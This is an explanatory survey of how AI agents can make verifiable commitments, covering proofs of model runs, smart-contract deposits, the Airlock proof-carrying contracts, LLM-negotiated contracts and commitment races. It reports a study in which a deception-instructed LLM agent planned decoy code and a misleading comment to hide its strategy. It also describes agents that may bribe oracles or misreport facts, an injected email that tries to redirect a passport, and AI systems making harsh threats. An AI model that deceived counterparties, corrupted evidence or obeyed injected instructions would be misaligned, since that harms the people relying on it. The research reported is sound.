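The guarantee rests only on cryptography, so agents don't need to trust a chip maker or a data centre. The proof shows that a $40 bid came from the committed model and input, but not that the input was true, for instance that stocks really were at the stated level. It also covers only one run that has already happened, whereas DupocBot searches for a proof of what the other program will do. A rival therefore can't use a proof about a normal week to learn how the model would respond to a shortage.

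Proofs are also slow to produce. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark from Modulus Labs, a company that develops such proofs, in which a high-end server with 128 gigabytes of memory took about a minute to prove one run of a simple network with 18 million parameters. Allen and colleagues consider this several orders of magnitude too slow for the largest language models. Later systems such as zkLLM and DeepProve are designed for language models and reduce the computation required, but they still describe these systems as early-stage infrastructure that cannot replace ordinary model serving.

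The proofs work with whole numbers, so most systems round the model's numbers to a coarser scale to keep the computation manageable. The rounded model's output can differ from that of the full-precision model, so a firm might test the original and then be bound by a proof about a slightly different model. Most systems also reveal the network's structure, even when they hide its weights.

For now, the method suits small models that control an important step. In a demonstration by NovaNet, an agent ran a machine-learning model to decide whether to authorise a payment, produced a proof of that decision and recorded the proof's hash on a blockchain.

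### Cheaper checks

If a firm has money at stake, its rival may not need a proof for every output. In what Allen and colleagues call the optimistic approach, the firm puts down a deposit, runs the model on its own machines and posts only the result to a smart contract. The result becomes final unless someone disputes it within a set time.

A smart contract cannot run a large model itself, so it settles a dispute about the model's output by narrowing it to a single step. Both parties have recorded a hash of the computer's memory after every step. Each party then submits its hash from the halfway point to the contract. If the hashes match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the range in this way until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. It then runs that step itself, and the party that was wrong loses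 its deposit.

The method works well for ordinary programs but less well for neural networks, because two honest runs can give different results. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps four digits and adds 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1001. Different chips add in different orders. The system Verde solves this by fixing the order, while TAO accepts any result within a tolerance that it sets for each kind of operation. The same problem affects programs that cooperate by simulation, since a firm that runs a copy of its rival's agent on a different chip may see a bid that the original would not make.

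Statistical proofs are even faster. The firm commits to its weights in advance, and to the activity of every neuron after each run. The rival then picks an output neuron at random and traces one path back to the input, checking at each layer that the numbers fit the committed weights. This adds only milliseconds and gives an answer immediately. It can catch a firm that has swapped in a different model, because a model that behaves differently enough also has different internal activity. It does not yet reliably catch a firm that makes up the whole record of neuron activity.

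### What language models make of each other's programs

All these methods establish which program is running or has run, but the other agent still has to work out what that program will do. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can do this for every program, so in practice an agent would probably ask a language model to read the code.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how well language models predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also tested versions with random strings in place of the names in the code, so that the models couldn't guess from a telling name. The table shows the percentage of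 correct predictions for four of the twelve models.

| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, step-by-step reasoning | Renamed code, immediate answer | Renamed code, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 79.7 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | – | 84.2 | – |

o4-mini reasons before answering by default, so it has only one figure for each version. It had the best results on both, but with renamed code it was still wrong about nearly one strategy in six. The models did worse on strategies that randomise.

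These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably score higher. But the task was easier than the bicycle makers'. It counted a strategy that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh as cooperative, and none of the strategies was written to mislead a reader. The models may also have seen the library during training, in which case they could recognize its algorithms even with the variables renamed.

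In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs itself. In each of ten cycles, two agents each submitted a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. Each program received the opponent's current code when it ran. Between cycles, the agents saw each other's code and the results, then wrote new programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent. One kind was told only to maximise its score, another to do so cooperatively and without deception, and the third to mislead its opponent where that helped.

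The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

Only agents instructed to be deceptive used feints with any frequency, according to GPT-4o's classification of the programs. These deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds, and most of their programs defended against exploitation.

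One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to use bland function names, a decoy function and a comment calling the code a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained the simulation but neither the decoy nor the comment, so a careful reader could have found the simulation. The plan to deceive was in a separate text that GPT-4o saw but the opponent did not. An agent that can inspect only the code can detect such a plan only by inferring it.

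The programs relied on each other's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. This works because the game lasts ten rounds, so a player can punish a defection in the next round. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition rather than from readable code, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether these agents would cooperate in a single purchase.

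Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

A smaller test was closer to CliqueBot. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3, without coordinating, each wrote a program for a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each was instructed to cooperate if the other's program looked similar enough to its own. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves, evidently without needing identical text. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

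However, the instructions encouraged both sides to cooperate, and some of the suggested methods would be easy to fool. One was to count how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code. A firm that wanted to exploit such a program could fill its own code with the word "COOPERATE".

Lin and colleagues revise programs more systematically. Their language model rewrites one agent's code while the other's stays fixed, then switches to the other agent. It uses the scores and automatic tests that catch code that fails to run. But in their coordination and food-gathering games, the agents benefit from working together and have little reason to hide anything, so the results don't show how the method would perform between rivals.

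### Cooperating on incomplete information

An agent whose code reader misjudges one program in six can't be certain what its rival's program will do. Duclaux and colleagues model this situation, which they call partial transparency. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs the other side might have submitted, rather than the other side's exact code. A rule called a transparency map sets the distribution for each program the other side could choose. If the map always puts all the probability on the program actually submitted, the result is the original program game. If it gives the same distribution whatever the other side submits, the result is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

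DupocBot needs a small change to work with a belief. The new version searches for a proof of cooperation from each program to which the belief gives some probability. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds one, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, which Duclaux and colleagues call caution. Suppose one bicycle maker's program assigns a 70% chance to facing a provable cooperator and a 30% chance to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if α = 0.6 and defects if α = 0.8. If it cooperates and the rival turns out to be DefectBot, it receives the sucker's payoff, which could never happen to the original DupocBot.

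Duclaux and colleagues then tested how much information cooperation requires. They used the eight kinds of program from their earlier simulations and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. They measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes.

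Duclaux and colleagues generated the beliefs using two types of map. Behavioural maps made two programs hard to tell apart if they acted alike against most opponents, while syntactic maps did so if their source code was similar. For each type, they calculated the equilibria and repeated their population simulations at all 909 combinations of 101 transparency levels and nine caution levels.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With behavioural maps and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural maps and 0.07 for syntactic ones. With α = 1, where a program cooperates only if it is certain, both types of map required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection,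 except in three narrow ranges at low transparency where they kept cycling.

If this carried over to real agents, two firms could cooperate without knowing everything about each other's software. But a firm that made its agent more cautious to protect against mistakes would have to receive more information before any cooperation was possible.

The exact thresholds may well not carry over to other settings. The players could choose only from eight known programs, and their beliefs always followed from the program the opponent had actually submitted. They could not write a new program designed to resemble a cooperative one, as a firm with a capable language model could. The sharp threshold also depends on an unproven assumption about the outcome of some searches. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

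Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can control, and are mainly interested in keeping it low enough to prevent collusion. In the bicycle example, that designer might be the battery supplier, which loses money if the two buyers hold the price at $40. It could minimize what the agents learn about each other in the auction, for instance by taking sealed bids and not naming the bidders. The two firms could still exchange code or attestations elsewhere.

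## How a smart contract enforces a deal

If bidding above $40 costs a bicycle maker more than it gains, its rival needs to know only that the deposit is in place, what the contract's code will do with it, and how the code will detect a high bid. The rival does not need to understand the agent that places the bids. A smart contract makes it easy to check the deposit and what the code will do with it, but how the code will detect a high bid remains difficult to check.

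### One contract from start to finish

The contract between the two firms might work as follows.

1. One agent writes the terms as code and puts the contract on the blockchain. The code records both firms' addresses, the $40 limit, the last day of the quarter and the oracle's address. Anyone can inspect a contract at any time, as Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) point out in *Game theory on the blockchain*. The rival's agent can therefore check the code before paying, but so can the battery supplier or a competition authority.

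2. Each agent pays in $100,000. The deal takes effect only when both deposits have arrived. If one is still missing after three days, the other firm can take its money back. Without this rule, the firm that paid first would be bound alone.

3. The contract then does nothing until someone calls one of its functions. The function that moves a deposit accepts calls only from the oracle's address.

4. If a firm bids $45, the oracle takes the bid from the supplier's auction record and reports the bidder, price and date. The contract checks that the report came from the oracle, that the date falls within the quarter and that the price is above $40. It cannot check that the bid really happened.

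5. If the report passes these checks, the contract immediately sends the bidder's $100,000 to the other firm.

6. If no such report arrives, either agent can call a closing function that returns both deposits. This function works only from a week after the quarter ends. Otherwise, a firm could bid $45 on the last day and collect its deposit before the oracle reported the bid.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a device like this multilateral because it needs the consent of several parties. An agent can also commit unilaterally, for instance by taking an action that is hard to reverse. Separate promises can have the same effect as one joint contract if each depends on the other party's conduct.

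The week's delay also guards against tampering with the order of transactions. The operators who add transactions to a blockchain choose their order, and *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how some of them profit from this. An operator can simulate the results of waiting transactions and insert its own just before or after someone else's. A firm that had bid too high might pay an operator to put its closing call ahead of the oracle's report, but because of the delay, the operator would have to hold up the report for a whole week, which would be much harder.

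### How large the deposit must be

Let d be the size of each deposit, in the same units as the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A firm that defects loses d to its rival. If both defect, each loses its own deposit and receives the other's, so the two transfers cancel.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | d, 5 − d |
| First defects | 5 − d, d | 1, 1 |

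If the rival cooperates, a firm gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − d for defecting, so cooperating is better when the deposit d is larger than T − R = 2. If the rival defects, the firm gets d for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when d is larger than 1. A deposit above 2 therefore makes cooperation a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither firm has to predict the other's behaviour or read its code.

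A deposit that is too small changes the firms' incentives but does not secure mutual cooperation. With d = 1.5, a firm that defects alone gets 3.5 and its rival gets 1.5, while mutual cooperation still gives each firm 3 and mutual defection still gives each 1. Each firm's best reply is now the opposite of the other's move, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a game of Chicken.

Sun and colleagues apply the same rule to a game about a traffic light. In one situation, the light tells one driver to stop and the other to proceed with caution. The second driver gets 6 for obeying but could get 7 by driving fast. A stake of more than 1, destroyed if that driver disobeys, makes obeying the better choice.

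If the deal holds, both firms get their deposits back, so the main cost is having the money locked up. At 5% annual interest, locking up $100,000 for a quarter costs $1,250.

The harder problem is that the firms set the deposit before they know how much they could gain by breaking the deal. Suppose outbidding the rival is usually worth $60,000 to a firm but would be worth $300,000 in a severe shortage. The $100,000 deposit holds the firm to the deal in an ordinary quarter but fails in the shortage, when the deal matters most. The contract cannot recover the difference, because it controls only the money that the firm paid in. According to Sun and colleagues, schemes that penalise defection rather than prevent it generally have this weakness where payoffs are occasionally extreme. They cite an April 2023 incident in which someone exploited such a mismatch on a blockchain, causing a $20 million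 loss.

### When the contract cannot observe the breach

So far, the oracle has reported every high bid. Suppose instead that it reports a breach with probability q. A firm that defects against a cooperating rival then expects 5 − qd, and cooperating is better only if

d > 2/q.

If the oracle detects half of all breaches, the deposit must be above 4. If it detects one in ten, the deposit must be above 20, ten times the threshold with a perfect oracle. If it detects none, no deposit is large enough, and the firms are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma even with $200,000 held in the contract.

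A firm can choose a breach that the oracle will miss. It might bid $40 in the auction and pay the supplier a "handling fee" of $5 per cell by bank transfer. The oracle would correctly report a bid of $40, and the contract would return the deposit.

False reports are also a danger. The rival receives the forfeited deposit, so it gains $100,000 if the oracle reports a high bid that never happened, and it would pay the oracle almost that much to do so. A larger deposit therefore deters more breaches but also increases the reward for corrupting the evidence. If the contract destroyed the forfeited money, the rival would no longer profit directly from a false report, and the deposit would still need to be above 2.

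Destroying the money does not help if the corrupt party gains in another way. In the traffic-light game, drivers who follow an honest signal get an average payoff of about 4.3. Sun and colleagues point out that a driver could get 7 by bribing the light's operator for priority every time. This driver never disobeys the signal, so it never loses its deposit. More generally, they expect agents to misreport the facts a contract depends on, and even to block other agents' messages so that the contract acts on the wrong information. Their evidence comes mostly from trading programs on blockchains, and they call for tests of how well AI agents cooperate under the same conditions.

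### Contracts as moves in a game

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach study contracts that remove options, whereas a deposit only makes an option unattractive. They draw a game as a tree where each branching point belongs to one player, each branch is a possible move and each end point lists the payoffs. Deploying a contract is itself a move that cuts branches from the player's own branching points. The player must leave a way for the game to finish, and if it cannot tell two points apart, it must make the same cut at both. A contract that cuts nothing is equivalent to having no contract.

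Suppose the second firm in the Prisoner's Dilemma sees the first firm's move before it replies. The second firm has two branching points, one after the first firm cooperates and one after it defects. At each, it can cut cooperation, cut defection or cut nothing, which gives nine possible contracts. One can solve the game by writing out the nine resulting trees and working backwards from the end points, assuming that each player always picks its best remaining move. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

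With an empty contract, both firms defect and each gets 1. If the second firm cuts only the branch where it defects after the first firm cooperates, it in effect commits to copying the first firm's move, so both cooperate and each gets 3. None of the other eight contracts gives the second firm more.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player a contract has the same effect as making that player a Stackelberg leader. When both firms bid at the same time, the leader can commit only to a fixed bid, which is not enough for cooperation.

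The result changes if the rival can also deploy a contract after the first firm does. The first firm can write a contract that removes its own option to defect if the rival's contract has removed the rival's, and otherwise removes its own option to cooperate. The rival gets 3 if it gives up defection and at most 1 if it does not, so it gives up defection and both firms cooperate. This is a reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader announces a response to every strategy the follower might choose and can punish the follower for choosing a strategy the leader does not want.

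In this model, deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. The first contract can also contain a threat. In one of Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's examples, a player commits to an outcome that is disastrous for both sides unless the other player accepts a loss of 1. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) applies the idea to an exchange whose investors use a contract to threaten to move their money to a fee-free copy. Even without a threat, the player who proposes the contract may take most of the gain. Sun and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trained agents learned to offer contracts that left the others almost nothing.

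Finding the best contract can be very hard. The table gives the main results for players who do not randomise, where m is the number of points in the tree and ℓ is the number of end points.

| Contracts | Can players see all earlier moves? | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Time proportional to m |
| 1 or 2 | Yes | Time proportional to m × ℓ |
| 3 | Yes | In NP, conjectured to be NP-complete |
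| Unlimited | Yes | PSPACE-hard |
| 1 | No | NP-complete |
| k | No | Σₖᴾ-hard |

For a tree with 999 points, 500 of them end points, the method for two contracts takes on the order of half a million steps, which is trivial for a computer. A computer can also quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

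The symbol Σₖᴾ stands for a series of problem classes, each probably harder than the one before. With three contracts, for example, the first player needs a contract that leaves the third player a suitable reply whatever the second player chooses. For k contracts and for an unlimited number, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove only that the problem is at least this hard. An upper limit is difficult to prove partly because some contracts are too long to write down in a reasonable amount of space.

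These are worst cases, and the bicycle makers' game is tiny. But in a market where many agents can deploy contracts that react to each other, even a very capable agent may be unable to work out which contract is best or predict the consequences of the one it has just signed.

### What the code leaves out

In the tree model, a contract can refer to every move in the game, but a real contract covers only what its drafters thought to write down. The bicycle makers' code mentions two firms and one price in dollars, so it does not cover a subsidiary that buys the same cells for $45, a bid in euros, or an improved cell that the supplier introduces halfway through the quarter. In a lawful deal, a judge could ask what the parties had meant, but the smart contract runs as written.

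The contract also runs as written when its code is wrong. Suppose the oracle reports prices in cents, but the contract compares them with 40, a limit meant in dollars. A permitted bid of $38 arrives as 3,800, and the bidder loses $100,000. Because the code is public, the rival may notice the error first and keep quiet. A clause that let the firms cancel would help, but it would also make the deal less binding.

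### Proofs that come before the action

Forfeiting a deposit punishes a breach after it has happened, and a blockchain cannot stop an agent from sending an email or booking a hotel. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to prevent such actions when they would breach an agreement. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each time it calls a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects the agreement. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct.

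In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model with a fixed prompt, which both sides approve in advance, gives the ratings. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of €300. It pays the fee when the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted, and refunds it if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

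In the illustration, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns it. The agent then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books the first night for €900. Later, an email tells it to send the passport to a fake visa office, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock also rejects a premature claim for the fee, then pays once the visa arrives, without asking the family for approval.

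The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. For each tool, the contract includes a model D of everything that could happen during a call, including delays and failures. Let v be what the agent can see, and let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract's terms. For a call with input i, the agent must prove two things about every state s that satisfies C and looks like v:

- the model covers a call with input i from state s;
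- for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

In the formula, D(i, s, s′) means that the system might pass through s′ during the call. After the €900 booking, the agent can prove that another booking of up to €1,100 is safe. It cannot prove this for one that might cost €1,200, because the total could reach €2,100. It does not have to prove anything about its plan for the rest of the trip or its own reasoning. Circumstances may change while the agent looks for a proof, so it must also show that the call would still be safe after a stated number of the Airlock's own routine steps.

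Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold from the contract's start until it closes, whatever the agent tries. They also prove that the fee is paid out only if the goal has been met, and that a contract with a deadline begins to settle or terminate by that deadline. They checked the formal results in Lean. The proofs do not show that the agent will finish the job, or that a bank will complete a payment once the Airlock has ordered it.

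The guarantees also rest on conditions that the parties must establish or take on trust:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs as designed. The parties use remote attestation to check its software.
- Each tool's model includes everything that the tool can do. If a hotel can add a fee that the model leaves out, the trip may cost more than €2,000.
- The Airlock's records match the world. A hotel may cancel a room that the records still show as booked.
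- The terms express what the parties want. A contract could require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that their dates match.
- The agent has no other way to act on the outside world.

Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract, but the $40 pact would need to bind two agents. Isolating the agents would not stop a manager at either firm from bidding $45 by phone. The researchers also have not tested whether agents can find the proofs in time, or at what cost. The method best suits an agent like the one that books the family's trip, whose important actions all pass through a few tools that the Airlock controls.

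### Contracts that language models negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write their own contract terms. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. The start and goal squares are green, and the rest are red or blue. A player uses up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player has 14 red chips, the other has 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

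In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves but can break these promises. Each player can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards and needs exactly two chips from the other on another 20. On the remaining 40, only one player needs help. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each mostly against a copy of itself, and told them to care only about their own score.

Before play, the models had up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract. A coded trading contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player who cannot pay scores zero. A coded points contract transfers up to 20 points when a player finishes. For both, another model, Qwen-3-235B, turned the negotiation into code, which the players then had to approve. A natural-language contract is the text of the negotiation. Qwen-3-235B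 read it each turn and judged whether it covered the proposed move.

The table gives the averages for all six models and all boards.

| Contract | Games in which both finished | Joint score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% |
| Coded trading | 79% | 89% |
| Coded points | 62% | 78% |
| Natural language | 57% | 75% |

On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded trading contract, and 46% with a natural-language one.

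Wyse and colleagues found that the last figure came from models trading less during the game, rather than from vague wording. The judge made three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, each time confusing a square with a nearby one that the contract did cover. Both kinds of trading contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed two, so most still had to trade. They proposed 1.4 further trades per game under natural-language contracts and 3.0 under coded ones, and accepted half as many under natural-language contracts. They apparently treated an incomplete agreement as if it settled everything, citing the existing contract in 94% of refusals to trade under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones.

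This does not fully rule out problems with the wording. Wyse and colleagues report the judge's errors only for moves it approved, so the figures do not show how often it wrongly refused one. Errors also occurred during drafting. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the first offer included a red chip for a blue square. The other player caught the mistake but also claimed that it could finish alone, which was impossible on that board.

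The clearest evidence for enforcement comes from games that paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each model needed the other. Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of its 102 promises when it moved first and none of its 31 when it moved second. With a coded trading contract, both models scored higher, whichever moved first. When GPT-4.1 moved first, its average score rose from 0 to 54, and Qwen-3-30B's rose from 8 to 47.

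Contracts helped less in another version of the game, where players swap chips on the spot and so don't have to rely on a later promise. In this version, players without a contract already achieved 93% of the maximum joint score on boards where each needed the other.

These results are only limited evidence about how contracts would work in the bicycle makers' auction. Five of the six models played each board only once under each kind of contract, and newer models may negotiate better. More importantly, the game records every move and holds every chip, so the contracts never depend on an oracle or on money they don't control. The experiments therefore test how well models draft and use a deal when enforcement is almost perfect.

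Even then, the two sides did not always gain equally. On boards where only one player needed help, coded trading contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Points contracts were often lopsided, and on 39% of these boards only one player was promised anything. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, but 5.1 when they could not. In points contracts, the player who opened the negotiation secured about 60% of the points at stake, even on boards where neither player had the stronger position.

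## Why agents race to commit first, and what it costs

The two bicycle makers' agents are playing Chicken when both demand first pick of a scarce shipment. The one that visibly commits first gets 1, and its rival gets -1. Both agents know this, so each wants to commit before the other.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a race to commit first can end in disaster even between very capable agents. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences.

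1. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.
2. It will also give in to a credible threat when resisting would cost more. It doesn't care whether the threat was unfair, because it looks only at what it can still change.
3. Giving in can invite further threats, and in everyday life this is usually reason enough to resist. When the stakes are high, or reputation counts for little, it may not be.
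4. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control what a later one does.
5. Each agent gains by committing early, before it has learned or thought much, although all of them would do better if everyone waited.
6. Two agents may commit in ignorance of each other and lock in an outcome that is terrible for both.

An agent commits "first" here if the other agent knows about its commitment before choosing. A firm that commits on Monday has no advantage over a rival that commits on Tuesday without knowing about Monday's commitment.

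Kokotajlo described these as strong claims "weakly held" and was not certain the problem is big. The second step is the easiest to doubt, since a developer could build an agent that refuses all threats, though that refusal is itself an early commitment and requires a definition of a threat. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet years later, they end up at war.

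The two standards can differ widely. Suppose the shipment holds 100 crates, and neither firm gets any without an agreement. The first firm could use all 100 crates, but the second could use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, so each firm gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each firm the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the first gets about 67 crates and the second about 33. If each firm commits to the standard that favours it, they claim about 117 crates between them, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

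Kokotajlo argues that brutal threats and costly fights may not be as rare among AI systems as they are among people today. An AI system could make a far harsher commitment than a person can, simply by altering its code, and could prove it more easily. It may also be harder to retaliate against. Commercial pressure could also encourage such commitments. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an "arms race" between AI assistants, because those that commit more credibly are more likely to get their way, possibly at other people's expense.

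### The race in numbers

Kokotajlo gives no figures, but the Chicken payoffs used earlier show how strong the temptation is. Let p be the probability that the rival has already committed to going straight and this agent hasn't seen it. Assume that if neither agent commits, both swerve and get 0. An agent that waits will find out about any earlier commitment in time to swerve. The expected payoffs are

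commit: p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 11p

wait: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p.

Committing is better when 1 − 11p > −p, which means when p is below 0.1.

Suppose each agent puts p, the chance that its rival commits, at 0.05. Each then expects 0.45 from committing and -0.05 from waiting, so both commit and each gets -10. Their arithmetic was correct, but their estimates of p were too low because each rival was making the same calculation.

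Agents that understand this will adjust p to match how often agents like them commit. If both behave alike, the only stable value of p is 0.1, as in the randomised equilibrium of Chicken. Each agent's average payoff is then -0.1, which is worse than the 0 they would each get if neither could commit.

The temptation grows if waiting gives the rival time to commit. Suppose a rival that hasn't yet committed will visibly do so with probability r if this agent waits. Waiting is then worth −p − (1 − p)r, and committing is better when

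p < (1 + r) / (10 + r).

When r = 1, the limit is about 0.18, so an agent that is sure it will otherwise lose the race will accept almost twice the risk of a crash.

All of this depends on a delay between one side making a commitment and the other side seeing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out.

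One remedy is to make the commitment conditional, so that an agent demands 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The agenda explains that this may fail because a rival that knows the agent will back down can demand more, so the agent may prefer a commitment it can't revoke.

When agents choose between irrevocable and revocable commitments, they face the original game of Chicken again, because the payoffs are the same. If both irrevocably commit to going straight, each gets -10. If only one commitment is irrevocable, the agent who made it gets 1 and the other gets -1. If both commitments are revocable and cancel out, each agent gets 0. Making a commitment revocable prevents a crash with a rival who committed earlier, but only by letting that rival win.

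Conditional commitments did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because punishing a defector there doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff. DupocBot gets 1 by defecting against a defector and would get 0 by cooperating. In Chicken, an agent that holds out against a committed rival gets -10, when it would get -1 by yielding.

### Committing without looking

The April 2025 online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and it can delay reading for as long as it likes. Each side can therefore think carefully and choose a demand that it expects to be compatible with the other's.

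The essay adds a penalty in case the guesses don't quite match. Suppose two agents share a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each agent's final share x then satisfies

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

which gives x = 47. A small overlap costs each side a few points, and nobody goes to war.

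The extra half-point penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping the other had asked for only 30%. If the gamble failed, it would still keep 49%, the most a modest demand could have earned.

The same rule can leave both sides with little or nothing when their demands overlap a lot. If both sides demand D%, and each destroys whatever the other takes above (100 − D)%, each ends up with (200 − 3D)%. Demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and demands of two-thirds would leave both with nothing. According to the essay, superintelligent agents will probably guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this.

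A day after posting, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, and three days later they reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might make an exception and yield to a rival that has turned itself into "a rock with an ultimatum", provided the rival committed before it could know about the exception. Yielding avoids a crash, and the exception can't have encouraged the rival to commit, because the rival didn't know about it. But if agents commonly reason this way, those that commit early and blindly will win after all.

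A commenter proposed that an agent should refuse the rock's offer anyway, to punish the decision to become a rock. This helps only if whoever made that decision considered the chance of refusal. If a rival committed earlier without considering it, refusal leads to the crash.

The essay also assumes that agents can avoid learning about each other. That would be difficult on a blockchain, where anyone can inspect a contract, and a rival could send a message announcing its commitment. After his doubts, the author still defended a narrower claim than the title's, that graded penalties can keep the damage small if both sides race and their demands overlap a little.

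### A vendor who commits first

Smart contracts can already encode commitments that depend on other contracts, so researchers have worked out what an agent could gain by deploying one first. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) give a small example of a "Stackelberg attack". They use the previous section's model, in which a contract removes some of its owner's moves.

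Several vendors sell popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. A popsicle costs nothing to make. It is worth $1 to a customer at the first vendor and, in this version, 10% less at each vendor after that. Without contracts, the first vendor can charge only 10 cents, because at any higher price the second vendor could win the sale. The customer gets the other 90 cents of value.

Now suppose everyone can deploy a contract, and the first vendor goes first. Its contract has three rules.

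1. If any other vendor commits to a price other than $1, the first vendor charges nothing.
2. If all the others commit to $1, and the customer commits to buying from the first vendor and paying it $1 on the side, the first vendor adds no further charge.
3. In any other case, the first vendor charges $1.

A vendor who undercuts the others sells nothing, because the customer takes the free popsicle instead. If every vendor charges $1, the customer gains nothing by going to another vendor. Complying is therefore an equilibrium, and the first vendor collects the full $1.

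The others comply only because they would do no better by refusing, so the first vendor might have to offer them a small payment. The order of commitments also matters. If the customer could commit first, they could get a free popsicle by promising the second vendor a few cents for undercutting. In the model, however, the customer commits last, so such a promise comes too late.

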